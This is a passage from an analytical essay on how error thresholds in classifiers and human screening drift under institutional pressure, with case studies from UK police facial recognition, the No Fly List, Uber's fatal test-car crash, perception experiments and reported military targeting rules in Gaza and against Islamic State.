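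The totals also don't show who was wrongly flagged. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people in the false alerts were Black. The police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends partly on who walked past the cameras. Eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about one time in 18 if half of the passers-by were Black, but less than once in 10,000 if a fifth were. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, because a false match requires someone on the list who looks similar. Independent testing found no significant demographic difference at the settings the police use, which is somewhat reassuring, but ten cases are too few to confirm it.

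The number of false alerts also depends on the length of the watchlist. Each added face is another chance of a wrong match, so a longer list raises the risk of false alerts even if the threshold stays the same. The officers who compile the list therefore share control over false alerts with whoever sets the threshold. The 2026 watchlists held between about 15,000 and 19,000 images, well above the 10,000 in the laboratory's test. False alerts have still been rare, with 13 confirmed in the log by early September.

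### Regulators and Parliament

A regulator can compare police forces and gains nothing from an extra arrest. Several public bodies already have some responsibility for police facial recognition, including the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, but none of them sets the threshold. The College of Policing, the professional body for officers, advises forces to make true alerts as likely as possible while keeping the false alert rate "to an acceptable level", but that sentence gives no figure for the level.

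Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, has said that police in England and Wales are "marking their own homework". That is a little unfair to the forces that use independently tested settings, though they do so by choice and are free to stop.

Courts can review a police force's choices after the fact. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* records that the force won a judicial review in April 2026, in which the court found its policy complied with human rights law. A ruling on one force's policy doesn't set a threshold for other forces.

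The government now plans to legislate. Its consultation closed in February 2026, and it published its response on November 4. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog, compulsory independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and a statutory code of practice that all forces must follow. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing bodies.

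These proposals were not yet law in late November. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed them in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on November 17, and looked forward to seeing the details when the government puts its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. He had watched recent deployments and seen differences in practice between forces. He found several questions unanswered, including how national technical and operational standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee began its own examination of police technology on November 25, according to its announcement, *New inquiry* (2026).

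A duty to test for bias may achieve little without a rule on which settings a force can use. The laboratory found no significant differences between groups at certain thresholds, but a force that passes the test at 0.64 could still deploy the same software at a lower threshold. In *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*, Wilding and Boffey quote Lindsey Chiswick, the national police lead on facial recognition, asking whether a force that has to test its software should also have to "operate at a certain setting". She said such questions were not really for law enforcement.

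Parliament has the best claim to decide how many mistaken stops are acceptable, since it represents both the people police stop by mistake and the victims of offenders they miss. But it is badly placed to choose the threshold itself, because a figure fixed in statute, such as 0.64, could become too strict or too lax as soon as police bought a new algorithm. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends putting general rules, oversight and key safeguards in primary legislation, and the details in secondary instruments that are easier to change. Parliament could then set a maximum error rate and require every setting to be published, and the code of practice could name the threshold for each approved algorithm.

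### Whether a threshold is policy

Scholars began to worry about who controls such choices before most public bodies used machine learning. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, studied Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once judged cases one by one. As the agencies automated, computers came to decide most cases, and the important discretion passed to the people who turned the law into software. Bovens and Zouridis worried that the usual checks on officials did not reach these designers.

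Live facial recognition fits this account only partly. An officer still decides whether to stop someone, but the threshold determines which passers-by the officer considers. A commander can adjust the threshold, and so take back some of the discretion that would otherwise stay with the designer.

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that government agencies make policy when they acquire machine-learning systems, even if they think they are only buying a product. Someone has to decide what the system should aim for and how much risk and uncertainty to accept. Under ordinary purchasing rules, a private developer can end up making those decisions without public participation or a reasoned record. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to deliberate over these decisions with experts and the public, and to choose designs that let officials see and contest the policy choices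 inside a system.

The main reply is that operators need to be free to adjust thresholds. Base rates, watchlists and dangers vary from place to place, and a public process can take months. Suffolk's commander couldn't hold a consultation while attackers were at large. A related worry is that publishing a threshold will help people evade it. That may be a serious problem in fraud control, where someone can adjust a claim until it passes, but it seems minor for face matching, since a wanted person can't easily find out what score the camera will give. The Metropolitan Police has published its setting for every deployment and still makes arrests at most of them.

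I think police forces have much more freedom to set thresholds than the need for speed justifies. That need supports letting a named commander make a temporary exception and give reasons for it, but not letting each force choose its normal setting, because that choice is rarely urgent. The Metropolitan Police adopted a threshold of 0.64 in July 2024 and was still using it more than two years later, so it had ample time to ask Londoners about it.

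## How pressure moves a threshold, and in which direction

People who control a threshold usually bear the consequences of only some of its errors. If they weigh errors by how much those errors harm them personally, the cost rule can predict which way they will move the threshold.

### Putting private costs into the formula

Suppose again that a missed fraud costs 10 and a false flag costs 1, counting the costs to everyone, so that the cut-off is 9.1%. Now let *a* be the share of the false-flag cost that the holder feels, and *b* the share of the miss cost. With these weights in the cost rule, the holder's own best choice is to flag a case when

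**p ≥ a × C_FP / (a × C_FP + b × C_FN)**

| Share of the false-flag cost felt | Share of the miss cost felt | Holder's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 9.1% |
| One tenth | All | 1.0% |
| All | One tenth | 50% |
| One tenth | One tenth | 9.1% |

A manager who is barely affected by either kind of error has no reason to prefer the wrong threshold, but may also have little reason to work at finding the right one. The threshold moves when one kind of error affects the manager more than the other.

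For example, a claim might have a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If flagging it causes an average total harm of 0.95 and leaving it causes 0.50, the office should leave it. But a manager who feels only a tenth of the harm from a false flag weighs 0.095 against 0.50 and flags it. This leaves the manager better off by about 0.4 and everyone together worse off by 0.45, because the claimant bears most of the harm from the inquiry. A manager doesn't have to be callous or do this arithmetic to drift toward flagging. Simply dealing with the problems that reach the desk will have the same effect.

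### Five pressures

Some pressures change *a* or *b*, while others attach a reward or a charge to the flag itself. If every flag earns the holder a reward r, correct or not, then a holder who otherwise feels all the costs will flag at

**p ≥ (C_FP − r) / (C_FP + C_FN)**

Setting r to 0.5 lowers the cut-off from 9.1% to 4.5%. Setting r to 1 lowers it to zero, so the holder gains by flagging everybody. A charge on every flag raises the cut-off. Each case in the table starts from 9.1% and changes one thing. The amounts are invented, so only the directions of the changes apply to real offices.

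| Pressure | What changes for the holder | New cut-off | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output quota | Every flag earns 0.5 | 4.5% | Lower |
| Limited review staff | Every flag uses extra staff time worth 1 | 18.2% | Higher |
| Publicized miss | A miss feels five times as bad | 2.0% | Lower |
| Complaints about false alarms | A false flag feels five times as bad | 33.3% | Higher |
| Revenue from flags | Every correct flag brings in 10 | 4.8% | Lower |
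| Revenue lost through flags | Every false flag also loses a sale worth 2 | 23.1% | Higher |

The effect of a quota depends heavily on what it counts. If only confirmed frauds earn the 0.5 reward, the cut-off falls only from 9.1% to 8.7%, and no such reward, however large, can push it to zero. A fixed target also has the same weakness as an alert cap, because staff must fill it with weaker cases when real ones become scarce.

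A shortage of reviewers should raise the threshold, because reviewing weak flags leaves less time for stronger ones. But managers can leave the threshold where it is and have reviewers check each flag less carefully.

A publicized miss has a date and often a named victim, and somebody usually asks who could have prevented it. The harm from false flags is spread over many people, some of whom never learn why a bank froze their account. Their complaints can push the threshold up only if they reach whoever controls it and ignoring them would hurt that person or organization. Paying customers can switch to a competitor but benefit claimants can't, so complaints about false flags should affect commercial filters more than welfare systems. Complaints about missing leads, like those from the British police forces, push the threshold down.

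Revenue can push a threshold either way, depending on whether the money comes from the flags or from the business they stop. When pressures conflict, as when a quota and a staff shortage arrive together, the formula can't predict the direction until someone knows which pressure is larger. Holders are also bound by law and professional standards, and some will defend a setting even when it hurts them personally, so the formula describes a tendency that a particular office may resist.

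### The No Fly List after a near miss

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. His father had met officers at the US embassy in Nigeria five weeks earlier. His name was already in an intelligence database, but no agency had nominated him for the terrorist watchlist, which American officials use to screen travelers.

The watchlist depends on human judgment rather than a numerical score. Agencies nominate people when they find a "reasonable suspicion" of links to terrorism, and a subset of those people go on the No Fly List, which bars them from boarding. That standard is still a threshold, and a very public miss put pressure on it. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012), an audit for the US Congress, reports that agencies then reassessed people already in government databases, adding some to the watchlist and changing the status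 of others. The number of US citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List more than doubled. The government issued new guidance on nominations in July 2010, and agencies nominated more people than before the attack, although they told the auditors they were struggling with the volume of information.

The private-cost formula predicts this direction. An official who leaves a future bomber off the list may face a congressional inquiry, but one who wrongly adds a traveler will probably never hear about it.

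The response fits the diagnosed failure less well. Two official inquiries found that the intelligence agencies held fragments of information about Abdulmutallab but did not piece them together. Adding more people whose files officials had already read would not fix that. Adding more Americans would not have stopped him either, since he was a Nigerian citizen traveling on a visa. But a lower bar can partly make up for agencies' failure to combine what they know, because a single fragment may then be enough for a nomination. The attempted attack was also evidence about the threat, and officials who had underestimated it had good reason to change their minds.

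More travelers missed flights or went through extra searches as the lists grew. The government was also taking over name matching from the airlines, which GAO said made it less likely that a passenger would be mistaken for someone on the list. A longer list therefore did not necessarily lead to more mistaken identifications, though it could still contain more people who posed no danger. GAO recommended that the government routinely assess the outcomes and effects of its changes.

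### Suppressed braking in Uber's test car

Uber's case went the other way. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that braking could no longer prevent it.

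At that point the car could still have braked hard to lessen the impact, but Uber had designed the software not to do so. If braking could not prevent a crash, the design relied on the human operator to take over. Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the software was driving. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that developers had disabled the self-driving system's own emergency braking and steering because these functions were known to behave erratically.

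A false positive here makes the car brake hard for nothing, and a false negative makes it fail to brake for a person. The development team sees every needless stop, which interrupts a test and could cause the car behind to hit the test car. The harm from a failure to brake falls on a pedestrian. The team also expected the operator to catch the software's misses, so the risk from them probably looked small.

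That expectation had become less safe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that on the night of the crash the remaining operator was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB found that Uber could have checked recordings of its operators' behavior but rarely did.

Suppressing erratic braking was a reasonable aim, since needless emergency stops are dangerous too. The NTSB objected that the design increased the risk without enough other protection. None of its findings links the braking rule to a complaint or a deadline, so the case is better evidence of which way the threshold moved than of why. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and made Volvo's braking system available during tests. The company told investigators that its newer software would have identified Herzberg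 and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, a better model would have avoided much of the trade-off between needless stops and missed pedestrians.

### Why temporary changes stay

Uber weakened several protections, and the combination was dangerous even if no single change was enough to cause a crash. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how this happens in hazardous industries. Rules never cover every detail of a job, so people try small variations. Managers reward the ones that save money, and workers favor the ones that save effort. Over time, these choices move practice toward the boundary of what is safe.

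The boundary is hard to see because a well-designed system has several defenses. If one fails, the others usually prevent an accident, so nobody notices the failure. Whether one person's shortcut is safe may depend on shortcuts that people in other departments have taken. For example, Rasmussen traces the Zeebrugge ferry disaster to decisions by people in different departments who were each trying to save time or money.

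The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the normalization of deviance. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found seals in the shuttles' booster rockets damaged in ways the design did not allow for. The shuttles kept returning safely, and the engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

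Thresholds can ratchet downward in the same way. If a commander lowers the threshold for one weekend after an attack, it stays low until someone decides to restore it, and that person may be blamed for the next miss. Staff have also grown used to the larger number of leads, so going back feels like a cut. The next emergency then starts from the lower setting. An office that reduces its threshold by 10% five times goes from 0.80 to 0.47, but a reviewer who compares each setting only with the previous one will never see a large change.

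Thresholds can also ratchet upward. If a company raises the threshold to make its safety filter less sensitive and nothing terrible happens that month, the change seems to have no downside, particularly if nobody checks the requests the filter no longer blocks.

Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins solve the problem, since people tend to use them up. Safety campaigns help only while someone keeps up the effort. He prefers to identify the boundary explicitly and make it visible to the people working near it. For a classifier, that could mean showing managers the current error rates next to the limits they agreed to.

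His evidence, like Vaughan's, comes largely from accidents, so it mostly leaves out organizations that felt the same pressure and kept to their limits. The theory explains how small changes can accumulate into a disaster, but it gives no estimate of how often they do.

### When the target becomes rare

A person's threshold can move even without pressure from a quota or a worried manager. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

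Warning people that blue dots would become rarer did not stop them from widening their concept of blue. Neither did telling them to be consistent, even with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the concept narrowed. They found the same widening among 48 students judging whether faces were threatening and 84 judging whether research proposals were ethical. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

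Studies of visual search had suggested the opposite. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. In a later, related experiment, volunteers looked for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays and missed a considerably larger share of them when 2% of bags contained a weapon than when 50% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues review such experiments in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) and note that rarity alone has raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

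In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) brought together researchers from both sides to find out why the results conflicted. They analyzed data from 51 people who each judged blue and purple dots online twice, once with feedback after each answer and once without. Both times, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback and looser when they didn't.

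The proposed explanation is that people without feedback notice only that "blue" has become an unusual answer, suspect they have become too strict, and loosen their standard. People with feedback see their errors, which are mostly false alarms when few dots are blue, so they become more cautious. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were bumpy or rounded, produced mostly the same results. But people who had already done the task with feedback did not become looser when the feedback stopped. They seem to have kept their stricter standard.

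Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People became much stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare, and the shift was larger when they received feedback after every trial. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably, so the shift was in their threshold. Its size is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

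### From the laboratory to the office

A threshold doesn't change by itself, so these experiments apply to the people who review a classifier's flags, label its training examples or decide what its category covers. If labelers gradually widen their idea of harassment as the worst posts disappear, and the company retrains its model on their labels, the new model will flag more posts at the same threshold.

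A moderator who decides whether a post counts as harassment is doing something like sorting dots along a range of colors, while an airport screener is searching for a particular object. The widening that Levari and colleagues found is well supported for sorting but much less so for searching. In several realistic tasks that Caruso and colleagues describe, including spotting cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback stopped people from becoming stricter but did not reliably make them looser.

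Experience does not dependably keep a threshold from moving. The pooled data showed no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. In one experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, summarized in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, experts missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. However, *Hip fracture or not?* found that when few images showed fractures, experts became stricter and novices looser, though the statistical evidence for this contrast was modest.

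Feedback is the hardest part of the laboratory findings to apply to real work. Laboratory participants can learn at once whether each answer was right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, points out that real screeners can't, because if someone already knew the truth there would be no need for a screener. Real feedback is also lopsided, since fraud staff see their false positives but few of their misses. Lyu and colleagues' explanation implies that this should make reviewers stricter, but they had not tested partial or delayed feedback and called for experiments to do so.

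The experiments are good evidence that human standards move when the mix of cases changes, but much weaker evidence for predicting what a whole agency will do. Most participants worked alone for about one session, with no supervisor, written policy or backlog. An organization can correct one reviewer's drift by comparing several reviewers, or make it worse by rewarding everyone for the same mistake.

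### Adjustment or drift

A threshold should move when the actual consequences of errors change. Suffolk, for example, allows a lower setting just after a terrorist attack. Some of the pressures in the table can also reveal such a change. A wave of complaints may be the first sign that false flags do more harm than the office had assumed.

The tendency to miss rare targets is partly justified. Under the signal-detection rule, a drop in the base rate from 50% to 10% makes the required likelihood ratio nine times as high. Radiologists should therefore require stronger evidence when cancer is rare, and even with perfect judgment they would miss a larger share of cancers. Whether they become too strict depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless follow-up. Levari and colleagues similarly distinguish between sensible and mistaken ways of widening a category. Shoppers can sensibly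 accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but police officers should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls.

An adjustment and a drift can produce the same new cut-off, so the cut-off alone does not show which one happened. The size of the change is a better clue. An office that moves its cut-off from 9.1% to 1% is now treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false flag, up from ten times, and it should be able to explain what made misses so much worse. A rise in fraud would not be enough, because with calibrated scores, more fraud raises the probabilities themselves, and more claims reach the old cut-off.

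Timing also helps show whether a threshold was adjusted to new costs or moved under pressure. A written estimate of the new costs, made before anyone saw which threshold it would produce, is evidence of adjustment. A change made in the last week before a performance target falls due, with the reasons added afterwards, suggests pressure, as does a threshold that drops after each scare and stays down when the danger passes. Comparing offices can provide even stronger evidence. If two offices face the same kinds of fraud and only the one with a quota lowers its threshold, the quota is the likely cause.

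The most direct evidence of whether the change was justified is its marginal precision, the share of cases scoring near the new cut-off that are correctly flagged. If the office still considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false flag, that share should be at least one in eleven, whatever the average across all the added flags. The calculation must also include harm to people outside the office. Otherwise, it will only show that the change fits the office's own weighting of the two errors.

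For the No Fly List, such evidence is unusually hard to get. A person barred from a plane cannot attack it, so the absence of an attack fits both a correct listing and a mistaken one. Officials can still record why they added each name, review the evidence after a fixed period, and count how many names added after December 2009 they would still add today.

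## Military targeting under demand for more targets

Israeli intelligence officers have described working under something much like an output quota, with superiors pressing them for more people to bomb in Gaza. One officer said his unit accepted lower scores on days when too few residents scored high enough. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) based this account on interviews with six officers for the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Guardian's parallel report isn't independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024). All six officers spoke anonymously, and no logs of scores, thresholds or approvals are public, so outsiders can't check most of what they said.

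### How people got onto the list

According to the officers, Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned the characteristics of known members, such as their communication patterns, and searched for other people who shared them.

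In earlier wars, Israeli officers had to cross-check evidence that a person was a senior militant before anyone could approve bombing him at home. Several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off on it, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, a summary of the Guardian's report. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, and there were far too many of them to vet under the old procedure.

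About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, the officers said, they could act on the list without looking at the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man. The military wings have no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant that Lavender had made a mistake. But B. said most of its mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and this check could not catch those.

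### The score and the definition

B. said that when the day's targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets. This is the clearest description of the score cut-off being lowered under pressure, but it comes from a single source.

The definition of a Hamas operative also changed. B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Under a broader definition, the system also marked police officers and civil defense workers, who in his view helped the Hamas government but posed little danger to soldiers. A second source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He worried that a model trained on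 civil servants' phone habits would also give high ratings to other civilians who use their phones in the same way.

The 10% error rate often repeated in commentary on Lavender depends on what the staff who checked the sample counted as an error and on the threshold in use when they drew it. They were looking for affiliation with Hamas. If they counted a police officer as affiliated, then a police officer on the list was a correct flag, and the true share of people who were not fighters was higher than 10%. The error rate can also change with the threshold. Suppose a strict threshold lists 20,000 people, 90% of them fighters, and lowering it adds 17,000 more, of whom 60% are fighters. The longer list contains 8,800 people who are not fighters, or 24%, while an officer who still assumed a 10% error rate would expect 3,700.

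B. defended the reliance on statistics, saying he trusted them more than the judgment of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said everyone there had lost people on October 7. A random sample is better evidence than an angry officer's confidence, but someone has to draw a new sample each time the threshold or the definition changes.

People surprisingly low in the hierarchy also controlled the list. A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed person came home. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision, and he said senior officers did not make such decisions.

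### How many civilian deaths a strike could cause

The third setting, which is separate from the classifier, is the limit on expected civilian deaths per target. Sources told Abraham that the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 in the first weeks of the war, whereas before the war the military had allowed none for low-ranking targets. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. Then, B. said, "they raised the number again".

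The limits on civilian deaths were far higher for strikes on senior commanders. One source told +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had authorized killing about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

The New York Times investigated the same rules in December 2024 and interviewed more than 100 people, including senior military officials. Its findings about who could approve what are more specific:

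- Within hours of the October 7 attack, an order gave mid-ranking officers the authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, according to The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters summary. Common Dreams adds that the Times was the first to report this order.
- The targets they could approve included thousands of junior fighters and minor military sites that earlier campaigns had not focused on.
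- An order of October 8 allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, Common Dreams reports.
- For some strikes on senior Hamas leaders, the military authorized killing more than 100 civilians.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had always acted lawfully, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*. The Times also found that the military later tightened some of the rules, but its tolerance for civilian deaths stayed above the prewar level. This is the best-documented of the three changes because the military acknowledges changing the rules, though it has not confirmed every figure.

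A fixed casualty limit for everyone on the list ignores how likely each person is to be a fighter. Suppose a commander would accept 15 civilian deaths to kill someone who is certainly a fighter. If there is only an even chance that the man is a fighter, the expected military benefit is half as large and the man may himself be a civilian, so by the same reasoning the commander should accept no more than seven other deaths. A unit that lowers the score cut-off without lowering the casualty limit has therefore, in effect, loosened that limit too. A limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant already implies an exchange rate between civilian deaths and military benefit, though no law sets one and many people would reject any calculation of this kind.

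Other pressures favored fewer strikes. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other sources said it stopped because of American pressure. E.'s timing is hard to fit with the rest of the testimony, since officers got blanket permission to use Lavender's list only about two weeks into the war, and another source said the military began tracking everyone on it a few weeks after that.

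### The IDF's denial and the dispute over the sources

The IDF rejects most of this. Its reply to the Guardian says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It says its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually. It also "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

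Some evidence against the first claim comes from a serving officer speaking in his official capacity. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI center in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described software that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decision. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture. The military had first used this system in 2021, and it may not have been Lavender, but the lecture shows that the military had a classifier with an adjustable threshold before the war.

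Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, have defended the targeting process. They describe tools like Lavender as a very preliminary step, after which more senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examine the recommendations. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send targets back. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the two accounts by suggesting that the IDF correctly describes what the tools are for, while the officers describe how they were used in the first weeks of a very violent war.

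Elliott's case rests partly on the military's announcement that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time, which would allow about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, and he doubts they could have reviewed targets properly at that rate. Seventeen minutes is short, though much longer than 20 seconds, and some of the sites would have been approved before the war. Those 100 hours also came before the blanket approval of Lavender's list, so the strike rate is evidence of haste in general but little evidence about the classifier.

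Cox, a former US military lawyer who had taken part in thousands of target reviews, objected in a comment under the article. He argued that having a lawyer review every file is good practice when time allows, but not required. He also warned against treating unnamed sources as reliable, since readers can't tell whether they are unbiased or how much they saw. He wrote that another reasonable reading is that the IDF cares about the law and used technology to improve its targeting. Elliott replied that many of the targets were probably not urgent, because there were no Israeli troops in Gaza to protect on October 8.

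Cox is right that anonymous testimony has limits, but the officers had little obvious reason to invent stories in which they approved killings in 20 seconds. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia writes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. But he thinks the number of targets makes it unlikely that people analyzed each one thoroughly. He has also seen no sign that the military corrected its models while using them.

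If the reports are accurate, these practices raise a fairly clear problem under the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters. Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that widening the definition of a Hamas operative undermined this rule and that checking a target's sex could never satisfy it.

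### The American casualty cut-off

The United States had its own numerical limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If planners expected a strike to kill no more civilians than the cut-off, the commander running it could approve it. Above that number, the request went to a higher level, possibly the regional commander, the defense secretary or the president. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former military lawyer said the cut-off was "a way of deciding who can approve the attack" and did not settle whether the attack could go ahead.

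Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air war against Islamic State, traces the civilian casualty cut-off to October 7, 2001. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because four people near him might have been civilians. Gersten, who was working on the operation, believed they were bodyguards. He told Defense Daily that Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, held a conference some months later to set limits in advance. If the limit was six and four possible civilians were present, a commander could strike without an argument. By this account, the cut-off began as a way to approve strikes faster, though human rights groups later valued it as a restraint.

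The numbers were usually classified, and the published figures do not always agree. Military Times (2016) gives several from current and former officials.

| Campaign | Reported cut-off |
|---|---|
| Iraq after the 2003 invasion | 30 |
| Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007 | As high as 26 for some targets |
| Afghanistan during the 2010 surge | 9 according to Military Times, as low as 1 according to BuzzFeed News |
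| Islamic State, early in the campaign | 0 for most targets |
| Islamic State, 2016 | 5 according to BuzzFeed News, up to 10 in some areas according to Military Times |

+972 Magazine uses Gersten's experience to show how unusual the Israeli limits were. He needed special permission from the head of Central Command, General Lloyd Austin, for a strike that might kill 15 civilians. The comparison omits what Gersten told Defense Daily next, that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best. Permission that is never refused sounds like a formality. The requirement may still have deterred weak requests, since an officer would probably not wake a four-star general at night for one, but there is no record of the requests Gersten decided not to make.

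Sylvia reports that Israeli officers also needed higher approval to exceed their limits, but those limits allowed far more risk to civilians. Gersten said the American cut-off for a low-level Islamic State commander was typically zero, while the Israeli order let mid-ranking officers risk 20 civilian lives to strike fighters with no command role.

### Moving approval down the chain

Until late 2015, almost every strike on Islamic State that put civilians at risk needed approval from Central Command's headquarters in Florida. Central Command then began to delegate that decision to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who led the campaign from the region. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that his deputy could also approve these strikes. Lower-ranking officers could too, depending on how many civilians were at risk.

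In April 2016, Colonel Steve Warren, a military spokesman in Baghdad, explained why headquarters in Florida had delegated approval of some strikes. A militant driving down an open road may be a target for only a few minutes, and a request to Florida takes too long. Warren told Military Times (2016) that the delegation happened gradually over six months, often by type of target. Once headquarters had seen enough requests to bomb oil trucks, for example, it could decide it no longer needed to see them. This practice is sensible, but it makes past approvals the reason to stop checking new requests.

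Warren said the change "does not translate to more civilian casualties", and a Pentagon spokesman said the standards for avoiding them had not changed. Yet six defense officials, speaking anonymously, told Military Times that the permitted number of civilian casualties had also risen. Before the change, the military had allowed them only in a few very limited cases. By April 2016, it permitted up to ten in several areas. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last a few hours. The riskiest missions still went to the White House.

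In December 2016, a new directive removed another step by letting some coalition troops call in airstrikes without clearance from the "strike cell" in Baghdad, a team that checked for enemy fighters and advised on targets. When journalists asked about civilian deaths the following March, a Pentagon spokesman said there had been "no loosening of the rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch (2017) objected that, whatever the military called the change, aircraft could now strike crowded areas with less information and fewer checks.

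The military's own inquiry into a strike in Mosul on March 17, 2017, *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017), found that coalition aircraft had bombed two Islamic State snipers who were firing at Iraqi troops. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know they were inside, because bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. It is impossible to say whether the strike cell would otherwise have found them, but the inquiry concluded that the general would have refused the strike had he known. A lower limit on expected civilian deaths would not have saved anyone, since he would have compared it with an estimate that was badly wrong.

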